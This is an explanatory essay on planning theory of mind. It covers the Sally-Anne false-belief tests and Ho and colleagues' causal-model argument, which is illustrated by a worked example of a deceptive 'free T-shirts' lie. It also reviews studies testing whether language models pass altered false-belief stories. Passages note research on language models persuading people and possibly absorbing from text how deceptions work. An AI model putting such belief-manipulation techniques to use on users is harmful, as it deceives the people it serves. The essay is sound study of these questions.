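# Planning theory of mind: testing whether an agent can plan around other minds or only predict them

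## Theory of mind and the tests that ask for a prediction

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what people do in terms of their mental states, especially their beliefs (what they take to be true) and desires (what they want). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching her purse. An onlooker thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there. If the onlooker can see the phone on the table behind her, he will still expect her to keep searching the purse, because people act on what they believe.

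The onlooker can also tell her where the phone is or, to keep her busy for a minute, lay a newspaper over it. Researchers call it planning theory of mind when someone uses theory of mind to choose an action for its effect on what another person thinks or does. The name comes from *Planning with Theory of Mind*, a 2022 review by Ho, Saxe and Cushman. Most experiments on theory of mind have tested only prediction. Whether a good score on such a test is evidence of planning ability is an open question, and it now matters in practice because the subjects include computer programs that talk to people all day.

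### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Prediction remained central in later work, and Ho and colleagues find that it motivated nearly every classic paper on the subject.

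Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. After each tape they offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. They thought it more likely that she understood what the actor wanted, but admitted that the experiment could not settle this. Sarah had climbed and reached for things all her life, so she might have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence.

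Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators with noticing a further problem. Predicting what someone will do is little evidence of theory of mind when that person's beliefs are true. If someone is looking for food and the chocolate is in the basket, an observer can predict that they will look in the basket just from knowing the chocolate is there. A better test needs a case in which the person's belief is false.

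The psychologists Wimmer and Perner built a prediction test for children in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to point to where the character will look for it when he returns. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reprints their abstract with the results. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith hypothesised that autistic children could not attribute beliefs to others and so could not predict what others would do. They tested this with a simplified version of the procedure in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), and that version became the standard false-belief task.

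Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it?

The right answer is the basket. Children younger than about four tend to say the box, where the marble really is. To reach the right answer by thinking about Sally's mind, a child must follow two characters, notice that Sally was not there to see the marble move, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. The child must then do what the test is meant to detect, which is to attribute to Sally a belief that the child knows is false and combine it with Sally's wish for the marble to predict that she will go to the basket. Bloom and German add that the child must also override the usually reliable assumption that people act in ways that get them what they want.

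A wrong answer may therefore come from trouble at any of these steps. Debbie Zaitchik's "false photograph" story of 1990 helps to separate them. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* retells a version in which Sally photographs a ball, Anne moves it, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. Bloom and German report that three-year-olds fail this task too, although nobody in the story needs to hold a false belief. Older autistic children pass it but fail the Sally-Anne task, which suggests that their trouble is with beliefs.

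### A rule that gives the right answer

A right answer is also ambiguous. The false belief in the story rules out one shortcut, assuming that people look where the thing is, because that would now give the box. But an agent could still answer correctly by assuming that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so this rule gives the basket without requiring any idea that Sally has beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about the Sally story in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Ho and colleagues make it with an office worker who could have learned, from knowing her friend for a long time, that he walks to wherever he last saw his favourite food truck.

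A rule about seeing need not be a rule about minds, because "where she last saw it" can be replaced with "where it was when she was last in the room", which gives the same answer and mentions only the positions of people and things. Using the rule and attributing a belief lead to different predictions when something other than sight determines what Sally thinks. If Anne telephones her to confess, a child who attributes beliefs will predict that Sally looks in the box, while a child who has only the rule will still predict the basket. Both children pass the standard test because Sally gets no such call in it.

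The same rule complicates research on infants. Because infants cannot answer questions, experimenters infer their expectations from how long they look at a scene. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* reported that infants seemed to carry one person's belief over to other people. The infants may attribute beliefs too generously, or they may attribute no beliefs at all and apply the last-place-seen rule regardless of who is searching. The design could not distinguish between these explanations.

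### Giving the tests to language models

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by making these predictions one after another. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers, so it can work through problems with several steps. False-belief tasks suit both because an experimenter can present one as a short written story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate to Michal Kosinski, who reported from 2023 onwards that language models passed classic tests of this kind although nobody had trained them to. Testers also had a practical motive. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that people already use language models as educators, therapists and companions, and that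 the good or harm the models do in these roles depends on how well they interpret and respond to what users think and feel.

According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski concluded from his results that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink their tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) reject this dilemma in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, using the mirror test as an example. In that test, experimenters put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and let it look in a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but it would not follow that the robot recognises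 itself or that the test is worthless for children. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish two things people may mean when they say a model has theory of mind. They may mean that it gives the answers people give, or that it reaches them by the kind of computation people use. A system can do the first without the second, just as a table of stored products gives correct answers to multiplication problems without multiplying.

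Bloom and German thought that failing the false-belief task tells an experimenter little but that passing it is informative, and that a two-year-old who passed would be big news. A language model's pass is harder to interpret, because its training text very probably contains the Sally-Anne story and its answer many times. The model might pass by using memory or surface patterns, which were never plausible explanations for a toddler's pass.

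### Three criticisms of the classic tasks

Moore and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the classic tasks, all of which apply to both children and programs.

The tasks do not directly test whether the subject understands mental states as causes. Sally goes to the basket because she both wants the marble and believes it is there. A subject can predict where she will go by associating people, objects and places, without understanding that her belief and desire cause her to go there. Moore and colleagues (2026) call these two kinds of understanding causal and associative theory of mind.

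The tasks also make the subject a spectator. The child or model hears about Sally and judges her, but cannot ask her anything or tell her anything. People mostly use theory of mind on others they are dealing with at the time, and Moore and colleagues cite evidence that watching and taking part differ in the brain. That evidence concerns people, and its implications for a program are unclear. Regardless of that evidence, story tasks never require the subject to notice that it doesn't yet know what someone thinks and find out by asking, as a person may have to do in conversation.

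Prediction is only one function of theory of mind. People also use it to explain what others did, to decide how far to blame them, and to choose what to do next. Ho and colleagues compare the usual emphasis on prediction to treating knowledge of cooking as a way to guess which dish will be served, rather than a way to make dinner. Wimmer and Perner came close to testing another function in 1983, when they also told children that the character now wanted to deceive a rival about where the object was, or to inform a friend. Of the children who had correctly predicted where he would search, 85% also said correctly that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one (where, unknown to him, the object really was). This took sophisticated reasoning about a lie, but the children were still only predicting what the character would do.

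A test can answer one of these criticisms without answering the others. In Francesca Happé's strange stories (1994), children have to explain why a character bluffed or spoke sarcastically, and a good answer must give a mental state as the reason. This comes closer to testing causal understanding than the Sally-Anne question does, but the child still takes no part in the events.

### Planning theory of mind

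Moore and colleagues define planning theory of mind as the ability to intervene on another agent's mental states to bring about desired actions. Intervening here means acting to set something, such as a belief, rather than observing it.

Suppose the onlooker at the start is the woman's husband, and they are about to leave the house. He expects her to search the purse for another minute, so he uses the time to find his own keys. He is planning around her behavior without trying to change her beliefs. He needs only a good forecast, which he could get as well from a rule about how people search purses as from reasoning about her mind. If he wants her to stop searching, he has to plan how to change what she thinks, perhaps by pointing at the table or ringing the phone. What works depends on her desires as well as her beliefs, since learning where the phone is will not stop her if she is looking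 for her glasses.

The two kinds of planning are easy to confuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "functional theory of mind" for adapting one's own behaviour to one's predictions about others, which the husband does when he goes for his keys. Moore and colleagues' definition also requires changing someone else's mind.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, illustrate the difference between predicting and planning by putting the participant inside the Sally-Anne story. In the usual version the participant watches Sally acquire a false belief, but in theirs the participant has to give her one. The participant has to arrange for Sally to see the marble in the basket, leave, and stay out of the room while the marble goes into the box, in that order. A participant who knew only the last-place-seen rule, that people look where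 they last saw a thing, might still work backwards from it to the same plan. But the participant would have to treat what Sally saw as a cause of her search, not just as something that tends to go with it. A record of what usually follows what does not distinguish the two, and Ho and colleagues argue from this that planning needs a causal model of minds.

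## The theoretical argument that planning needs a causal model of minds

Ho and colleagues distinguish two problems that people face with one another, predicting what somebody will do and getting somebody to do something. They consider three mental tools that might help: predictive models, habits and theory of mind. A predictive model records which things tend to occur together or in sequence, so someone who has it can observe one thing and form an expectation about another. A habit is an action that someone repeats because it brought a reward before. Theory of mind, as Ho and colleagues define it, is a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. Someone who has it can work out what would happen if a perception, belief or desire changed.

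They argue that a predictive model only lets people predict others and a habit only lets people influence them. A causal model does both, but it takes more computation. They expect people to use all three and to rely on the two that take less computation for much of daily life, so they don't claim that every successful influence on another person shows theory of mind. They think people need theory of mind when they want something new from somebody or when the usual methods are unavailable.

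### Harold's lunch

Grace, the office worker in Ho and colleagues' food-truck example, has a friend named Harold. This morning Harold saw his favourite truck in the north parking lot. It has since moved to the south lot, and Grace knows both facts. She can predict that he will walk north, either by reasoning about his belief or by using a rule she has learned from experience, that people look for things where they last saw them.

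Her experience doesn't cover unfamiliar events. She may have seen Harold arrive at an empty lot before and know how he reacts. She has never seen him arrive to find a gorilla or his grandmother there, but she can make a fair guess at his reaction by thinking about what he would believe and want. Ho and colleagues accept that a causal model helps with prediction too in cases like these.

Grace also has habits that affect Harold. He smiles whenever she uses a certain turn of phrase, and because she likes his smile, she has come to use the phrase more often around him. She need not have any idea why it works, or even expect the smile. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free, because the learner stores only how rewarding an action has been and no model of what the action does. This explains why people keep up habits after they have stopped wanting the result.

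Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. She knows what usually comes before Harold goes to the south lot (he is hungry, he has seen the truck there), but she still has to choose what to do herself. To plan, she has to imagine several actions, work out the effect of each and pick the best.

### Seeing the south door used, and making him use it

Suppose Harold always walks to the lot where he believes the truck is, and leaves the building by the south door only when he believes it is in the south lot. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that he believes the truck is in the south lot on 40 of 100 lunchtimes and in the north lot on the other 60.

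For someone watching, the door is a perfect predictor. Every time Harold leaves by it, he goes to the south lot. Write x for "Harold leaves by the south door" and y for "Harold goes to the south lot":

P(y | x) = 1

The line | means "given that we observe". Now suppose Grace urges Harold out of the south door on all hundred days, and he goes along with it. On 40 of them he was heading south anyway. On the other 60 he steps out of the south door, turns round and walks to the north lot, because the door has told him nothing about the truck. Statisticians write do(x) for making x happen, as opposed to seeing it happen:

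P(y | do(x)) = 40/100 = 0.4

He would have gone south on 40 days without her help, so her urging has achieved nothing at all.

The two numbers differ because Harold's belief causes both his choice of door and his choice of lot, while the door has no effect on the lot. When he chooses the door himself, his choice is evidence of what he believes. When Grace chooses it for him, it is evidence only of what Grace wants. To get the right number she must average over what he might believe, using how often he believes it:

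P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, believes south) × 0.4 + P(y | x, believes north) × 0.6 = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4

Grace knows the zero in that sum because she understands that people walk to where they believe their lunch is. She could not have learned it by watching Harold. In a hundred days he never left by the south door while believing the truck was in the north lot, so she has no such day to count, and watching for another thousand days would not give her one.

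That understanding also shows her that changing Harold's belief would work. In Ho and colleagues' example, she tells him to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck. Their other examples also distinguish predicting an event from causing it. An alarm clock predicts the delivery of the newspaper, and smoke predicts fire, but setting an alarm doesn't cause the newspaper to be delivered.

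### The free T-shirts

A poor predictor can also be the right variable to intervene on. Suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck without their officemate Luke finding out where it is. She says, "Harold, I saw that there are free T-shirts in the south lot." Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes to the lot, where he finds the truck.

If nobody in the office has ever mentioned T-shirts before a trip to the south lot, Grace can't learn from past lunchtimes that mentioning them might work. She can't have picked it up as a habit either, since nobody has ever rewarded her for saying it. She comes up with the lie by combining two things she already knows: that people go where they believe they can get what they want, and that Harold likes free T-shirts and Luke does not.

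The T-shirt example supports a stronger conclusion than the door example does. The door example shows that observation can mislead someone who wants to act, but an example about a barometer and the weather would show this just as well. The T-shirt example depends on the causes being beliefs and desires. Grace tells both men the same thing, and the plan works because they form the same belief but have different desires.

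### One model used in both directions

Ho and colleagues call theory of mind a unified solution because a person can use the same causal model to work back from actions to mental states and forward from mental states to actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical model of the inference from actions to mental states, also using food trucks as an example.

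In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch the animation conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was round the corner, even though no Mexican truck ever appears.

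The model reaches the same conclusion by Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift the probability of a hypothesis. For a single action A, with V standing for what the student sees:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The left side is the probability the observer wants to know, that of each combination of beliefs, desires, percepts and situation given what the student did. The last term on the right is the probability the observer assigned to the student's initial belief B₀, his desires D and the situation S before the student moved. P(V | S) is the probability that the student sees V from where he stands, and P(B₁ | V, B₀) is the probability that he then believes B₁, having started with B₀. P(A | B₁, D) is the probability that he acts as he did, given B₁ and D. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the product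 of the terms on the right for every combination and then scales the results to add up to 1.

In the model, the student is roughly rational. Each step slightly lowers his utility, and he chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), so when β is high he rarely picks anything but the best action. He is therefore unlikely to walk past a truck unless he hopes to find something better.

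A simplified example with invented numbers, which leaves out the agent's beliefs about the far spot, shows how the observer combines the evidence. The observer starts by treating the three trucks as equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent would walk past the Korean truck with probability 0.1 if it were his favourite and 0.9 otherwise, and he would turn back from the Lebanese truck with probability 0.1 if that were his favourite and 0.9 otherwise. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.09 for Korean, 0.09 for Lebanese and 0.81 for Mexican. Dividing by their total makes Mexican about 82% likely to be his favourite.

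Baker and colleagues compared the full model's answers with the ratings of 16 people across 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also built a rival model that used no mental states and based its ratings directly on cues in the student's movements, with rules such as "he wants what he walks towards". Its correlation was only 0.62 for desires but 0.77 for beliefs, almost the same as the full model's. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out from someone's path where food carts were, without seeing the carts themselves. The full model scored 0.91 and the rival 0.61, even though the rival had 48 adjustable weights for the task. The desire ratings and the second experiment therefore distinguished the two models, but the belief ratings in the first experiment could not.

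To plan, Grace uses the same model forwards. For each action *a* that she might take, she works out its expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(B₁ | a, B₀) × P(A | B₁, D) × U(A)

Here P(B₁ | a, B₀) is the probability that her action leaves Harold with the new belief B₁, and U(A) is how much she would like the action A that he then takes. The sum runs over every belief he might end up with and every action he might take. The middle term is the probability that he acts in a certain way given what he believes and wants. The observer used this same term to infer the student's mental state.

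Suppose Harold finding the truck is worth 10 to Grace, Luke finding out is worth −8, and Harold believes the truck is in the north lot. Urging him out of the south door is worth 0. Telling him the truth aloud is certain to get him to the truck but also informs Luke, so it is worth 10 − 8 = 2. If the T-shirt lie has an 80% chance of working on Harold and no chance of tipping off Luke, it is worth 8, so she tells it. If Luke goes home sick, telling the truth is worth 10, so she switches to it. Grace can work this out immediately, without having tried any of these options before, whereas if she told the T-shirt lie out of habit, she would keep telling it after Luke left.

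*Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model built to predict emotions could also be used to choose interventions. It used *GoldenBalls*, a television game in which two players secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share it; if only one steals, that player takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. The model came from *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan and colleagues, 2023) and predicts how strongly a player will feel each of 20 emotions after a round. Chen and colleagues asked people to make a given player feel more of a given emotion by changing one player's choice or leaving both alone. For the same task, the model forecast the emotion under every option and favoured options with higher forecasts, using the same exponential rule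 as above.

The model's choices matched people's with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version based only on money and 0.12 for one that left out the target emotion. In a second experiment, people designed whole rounds. The correlation was 0.78 for the players' choices but lower for the size of the jackpot, which people almost always made large even where it mattered little in the model. The results suggest that one model can serve for both prediction and planning. But participants could set the facts of the game directly and did not have to work out how to change anyone's beliefs.

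One direction of inference can also be part of the other. Grace's task would be easier if Harold could guess what she was trying to do, but to rely on this, she would have to model his model of her. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies this idea to planning programs that must act so that an onlooker can infer their goals. While searching for a plan, the program uses a model of how the onlooker would infer its goal, so the backward inference becomes a step in the forward one.

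This argument assumes that people act on their beliefs and desires. If Harold walks to the north lot out of habit, correcting his belief might not change where he goes. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, argue that a theory of mind that treats everyone as a rational planner would be badly incomplete, and they report evidence that people do take others' habits into account. Baker and colleagues also suspect that people overestimate one another's rationality. This error matters for planning because an agent that mistakes the cause of someone's action will try to change the wrong thing, such as a belief when the cause is habit.

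### What planning adds to the work

Prediction is easier than planning for someone who has a model. To predict, Grace only has to run her model forward from what she knows about Harold and see what is likely. When she plans, she usually wants something that would not happen if she did nothing, so she has to try many actions in the model to find one that leads to it. She also has to remember the promising actions and their values so she can compare them. Ho and colleagues conclude that planning places demands on theory of mind that prediction alone would not reveal.

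The model has to be abstract. "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out how badly he wants it, which dish he has in mind, and whether he likes the cooking or the service, but it keeps what matters for influencing him. Feeding him pizza and telling him that the food is poisoned are very different acts, but either would stop him wanting Lebanese food, so Grace can treat them as two ways of removing the same desire. Ho and colleagues support this argument with examples from artificial intelligence. Programs that play video games cannot plan more than a few steps ahead with a very detailed model of the game, and the successful MuZero system learns a model that keeps only what is relevant to choosing good moves.

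The causal model also needs parts that can be recombined. Harold's plan to walk north comes from a desire and a belief, and Grace can change either one without changing the other. This lets her reduce a large aim (make Harold happy) to a smaller one (correct his belief about the truck). She can also recombine the parts to represent situations she has never encountered, such as Harold going to the south lot for a T-shirt.

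Even so, there are far too many options. Grace could email Harold, show him a photograph, pay him to go south, or say that the Lebanese truck has gone bankrupt. If she had only thirty possible remarks and planned three ahead, she would have to consider 27,000 sequences. Ho and colleagues think that people manage this in two steps. They first recall options that come readily to mind because they have been useful or frequent in the past, then discard those that the present situation rules out. Telling Harold the truth comes to mind first, but because of Luke, Grace has to drop it and all its variants and wait for a different kind of option, such as a written note or the T-shirt lie.

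For these reasons, Ho and colleagues expect planning with theory of mind to be slow and effortful. In studies of planning generally, people take longer to respond and do worse when they have something else to keep in mind. But the prediction is hard to use as a test because practice makes plans automatic. If Grace has to direct Harold to the truck every day, she will soon do it without thinking. The demands of planning also reveal a weakness in many experiments, including those on teaching and on managing other people's impressions. These experiments offer only a handful of actions, so picking the best one is little evidence that a subject could have thought of it herself.

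### Folk psychology as a theory

The idea that ordinary people understand one another by using a theory predates this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* retells a fable by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Our ancestors talk only about outward behaviour until one of them, Jones, proposes that people also have inner episodes, rather like silent speech, which explain what they do. On this view, people began talking about thoughts for much the same reason that chemists began talking about atoms, which was to explain what they could see in terms of something they could not.

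Psychologists turned this into a claim about children, known as the theory-theory. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman (2012) say that an intuitive theory resembles a scientific one in three respects. It represents causes, including hidden ones, coherently and abstractly. It lets a person work out what would happen if she did something new, not just predict what will happen next. And it changes with evidence, which children get from watching others and from their own small experiments.

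The theory-theory long lacked an account of how children's theories change, and Gopnik and Wellman try to provide one using Bayes' rule. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* describes an example due to Goodman and colleagues. A child may begin with a model in which people's beliefs depend only on how the world is, so that Sally believes the marble is wherever it is. In a richer model, Sally's belief also depends on what she has been able to see. The simple model predicts well when people's beliefs are true, but each time someone acts on a false belief, the richer model becomes more probable, until the child adopts it. The child has then learned that what Sally sees affects what she believes, and so has a new way to change her beliefs, by controlling what she sees.

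Some versions of the theory-theory go much further. *Theory Theory To The Max* quotes Gopnik's view that scientists and children use the same cognitive devices, and her suggestion that great scientists owe their greatness to their childishness. Ho and colleagues' argument requires only that people's understanding of minds have the structure of a causal theory, whatever its origin. People may also grasp a predictive relation before they can act on it. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues start from the fact that adults' causal representations connect prediction with action, and investigate a gap between the two in toddlers.

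Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, looked for the causal structure in the interventions people choose. If an action needs both a belief and a desire, someone who wants to cause it must make sure both are present, while someone who wants to prevent it need only remove one. For example, to get Anne to the post office, you must make sure she thinks it is open and has something to send. To keep her away, you can either tell her it is closed or post her parcel for her.

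Participants saw cartoon animals and chose whether to do one thing or two to influence an animal's behavior. In one story, the aim is to get a monkey that likes grapes but loves bananas to go to a chair. Putting grapes on the chair changes what the monkey believes is there, and taking away the bananas makes it want the grapes. Adults chose to do both on 89% of trials when they had to cause an action and on 53% when they had to prevent one. For children aged eight to ten, the figures were 94% and 63%. Children aged five to seven chose both about equally often in both cases (78% and 74%), although children of that age usually pass false-belief tasks.

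A further experiment suggests that the children had trouble following two changes at once, rather than a specific difficulty with planning. When Wu and colleagues asked other five- to seven-year-olds only to predict what a given intervention would do, these children also failed to expect that changing both states would work better than changing one to bring about a new action. The older participants could have succeeded without considering the monkey's beliefs. Someone who assumed only that the monkey goes to the best snack around would also conclude that it takes two changes to bring it to the chair and one to get it off.

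### Whether a good enough predictor could do the same

Work published since 2022 has mostly built on Ho and colleagues' argument. Wu and colleagues call planning and intervention the litmus test of causal understanding, and Moore and colleagues take their definition of planning theory of mind from Ho and colleagues. The argument still has a gap concerning what the predictor has learned from.

A predictor trained only on observations of Harold will be wrong about the door, and more observations will not fix this. But suppose Grace's colleagues urged Harold to leave by the south door on a hundred randomly chosen days and recorded where he went. A predictor trained on their notes would correctly learn that urging him works 40% of the time. With similar notes on other things people had said to him, Grace could use the predictor to forecast the result of saying each one and choose the best. She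 would be planning with a predictor that contains nothing about what Harold believes.

The colleagues have to choose the days at random, or at least in a way unconnected with what Harold believes. If they urged him only after hearing him say that the truck was in the south lot, they would record a hundred successes out of a hundred, and Grace still couldn't tell whether the urging had any effect.

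Ho and colleagues could answer that such a predictor is a causal model. Their glossary defines a causal model as one that gives the probability of one thing when somebody intervenes on another, which this predictor does. The claim that planning needs a causal model then holds, but mostly because of how they define "causal model". It no longer follows that the model has to be a model of *minds*. A table of what Harold does after each remark would be enough, as long as Grace never needed a remark that wasn't in it.

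The argument therefore depends mostly on novelty. The table has no line for the T-shirt lie. Grace could add one saying that Harold goes wherever someone mentions free clothing, but she would need more lines for when he thinks the T-shirts have run out, and for every other thing he might want. Twenty things in twenty places make 400 lines. With beliefs and desires, she needs to know only which of the twenty things he wants, and that he goes where he believes they are. This is a good reason to expect a planner who deals with many new situations to represent mental states. But the advantage is that she needs fewer lines, and that helps with prediction too, as in the example of the gorilla in the parking lot. Answering a question about an unprecedented event may take as much understanding as an easy planning task. Planners, however, look for unlikely outcomes, so they go beyond their past experience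 more often.

A large network may also generalise well beyond its training examples. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes an early network from 2018 that learned to predict several kinds of agent with different preferences, and could then predict a new agent's behaviour from a few of its actions. Ho and colleagues cite the same work as an example of a statistical predictor. Critics worry that such networks find shortcuts, but accuracy alone does not show whether a network has found a shortcut or something that works like beliefs and desires. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that networks could learn fast approximations to their Bayesian calculations.

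Language models are a hard case for the same reason. Their training text is full of people telling or showing things to one another, or hiding them, often with an account of what happened next. These accounts are not randomized experiments, but their writers understood why the deceptions worked. A model may absorb some of that understanding, and the door example does not rule this out.

Chen and colleagues concede the corresponding point about people. They used the emotion model as a black box, taking only its forecasts, and they say that a less structured model that doesn't represent beliefs or desires could in theory have produced the same results.

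Ho and colleagues end with a list of open questions. The first is how an experimenter can tell whether someone who correctly predicts another person's action used theory of mind or a well-trained predictive model. The second is how to tell whether someone who successfully influences another person used theory of mind or habit. Their definitions suggest that an experimenter could check for habit by changing what the influencer wants and seeing whether she keeps doing the same thing. They also ask whether people can compress theory of mind itself into something automatic. If they can, both distinctions become harder to draw, because a quick and effortless response could come from theory of mind as well as from habit or a predictive model.

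Chen and colleagues propose two kinds of test. An experimenter could ask the subject to intervene directly on a belief or a desire, which would be possible only with a model that represents them. The experimenter could also move the subject into situations that the predictor's training did not cover.

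## Altered stories that show how surface patterns pass prediction tests

It is hard to put a language model in a situation its training did not cover, because that training includes so much of what people have written. Since 2023, researchers have tried a modest version of this by taking a false-belief story that a model answers correctly and changing a detail so that the right answer changes. They then check whether the model's answer changes to match. A model that has learned only how such stories usually go will keep giving the old answer.

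### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Kosinski's first report on language models appeared in February 2023. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) says that in his tests a version of GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 93% on false-belief stories, about the level of a nine-year-old. Trott and colleagues published *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* also in 2023, and later descriptions of its result differ. Moore and colleagues cite it as early evidence that models can answer such stories correctly. Hu and colleagues list it with the negative findings, because GPT-3 struggled to match or explain what people did. Both descriptions can be right, since a model may answer many stories correctly and still do worse than people.

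Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to Kosinski within the month, using Kosinski's own stories and method. One of the stories goes roughly like this:

A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside it, but she reads the label.

The right answer is that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 the story followed by an unfinished sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and recorded the probability of each next word. "Chocolate" got 99%. When the sentence had Sam open the bag and look, "popcorn" got 100%, so the model's answers separated the contents from the belief. Ullman then changed the bag:

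A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents, but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.

Now Sam should believe the bag holds popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. It gave "chocolate" 98% when the bag was opaque but Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself.

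Ullman also altered a story like Sally's, in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. In one altered version, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. Like Anne's telephone call to Sally, this doesn't change where John last saw the cat, so the last-place-seen rule still predicts the basket. GPT-3.5 gave the basket 97%.

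But the last-place-seen rule does not explain another result. When the unfinished sentence was about Mark, who had put the cat in the box himself, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking it was in the basket. Mark last saw the cat in the box, so even the rule leads to the correct answer, the box. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned a cruder pattern from repeated exposure to such stories, that people in them look for things in the wrong place.

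Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider set of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, a paper named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Hu and colleagues report that the models failed on adversarial examples, which are items built to defeat shortcuts. Shapira and colleagues concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' apparent theory of mind.

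Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails at 213 × 261, nobody should report that it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because a machine that had learned the general method could also multiply the larger numbers. This is a good argument against crediting a model with a general ability, but it assumes that the failed question required only that ability.

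### What else an altered story tests

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, examined that assumption by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time to see which step caused the models' errors. They found that models often did badly because they missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

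Whether this excuses the models is debatable. A model that doesn't infer that the popcorn is visible through clear plastic may only lack a fact about plastic. But if it infers that and still doesn't conclude that Sam now knows about the popcorn, it is missing a fact about minds. A planner would need that fact whenever showing somebody a thing is easier than telling them.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on altered items, though still much better than models. Ullman had assumed the changes would be trivial for people.

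Written stories raise a difficulty that puppet shows don't, because a reader assumes that the writer mentioned a label for a reason, while a child watching puppets simply sees it on a bag. Hu and colleagues quote an item from Shapira and colleagues about a hard drive that holds audio files but is labeled "video files". A new engineer finds the drive, her boss tells her to ignore the label, and she then reads it. Before she finds the drive, the narrator calls the label confusing, which may lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them give too much weight to the false label. Ullman's telephone story has a similar flaw, because it keeps the original closing line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

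When a model fails after a small change to a story, its earlier success did not come from an ability that can handle that change. Researchers need to test further versions of the story to find out which ability the model lacks.

### Five controls and the shortcuts they catch

The simplest control is a matched story in which the character's belief is true, such as one where John stays in the room and watches Mark move the cat. As *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out, an agent could pass false-belief tasks just by assuming that the character will make a mistake, which gives the wrong answer when the belief is true.

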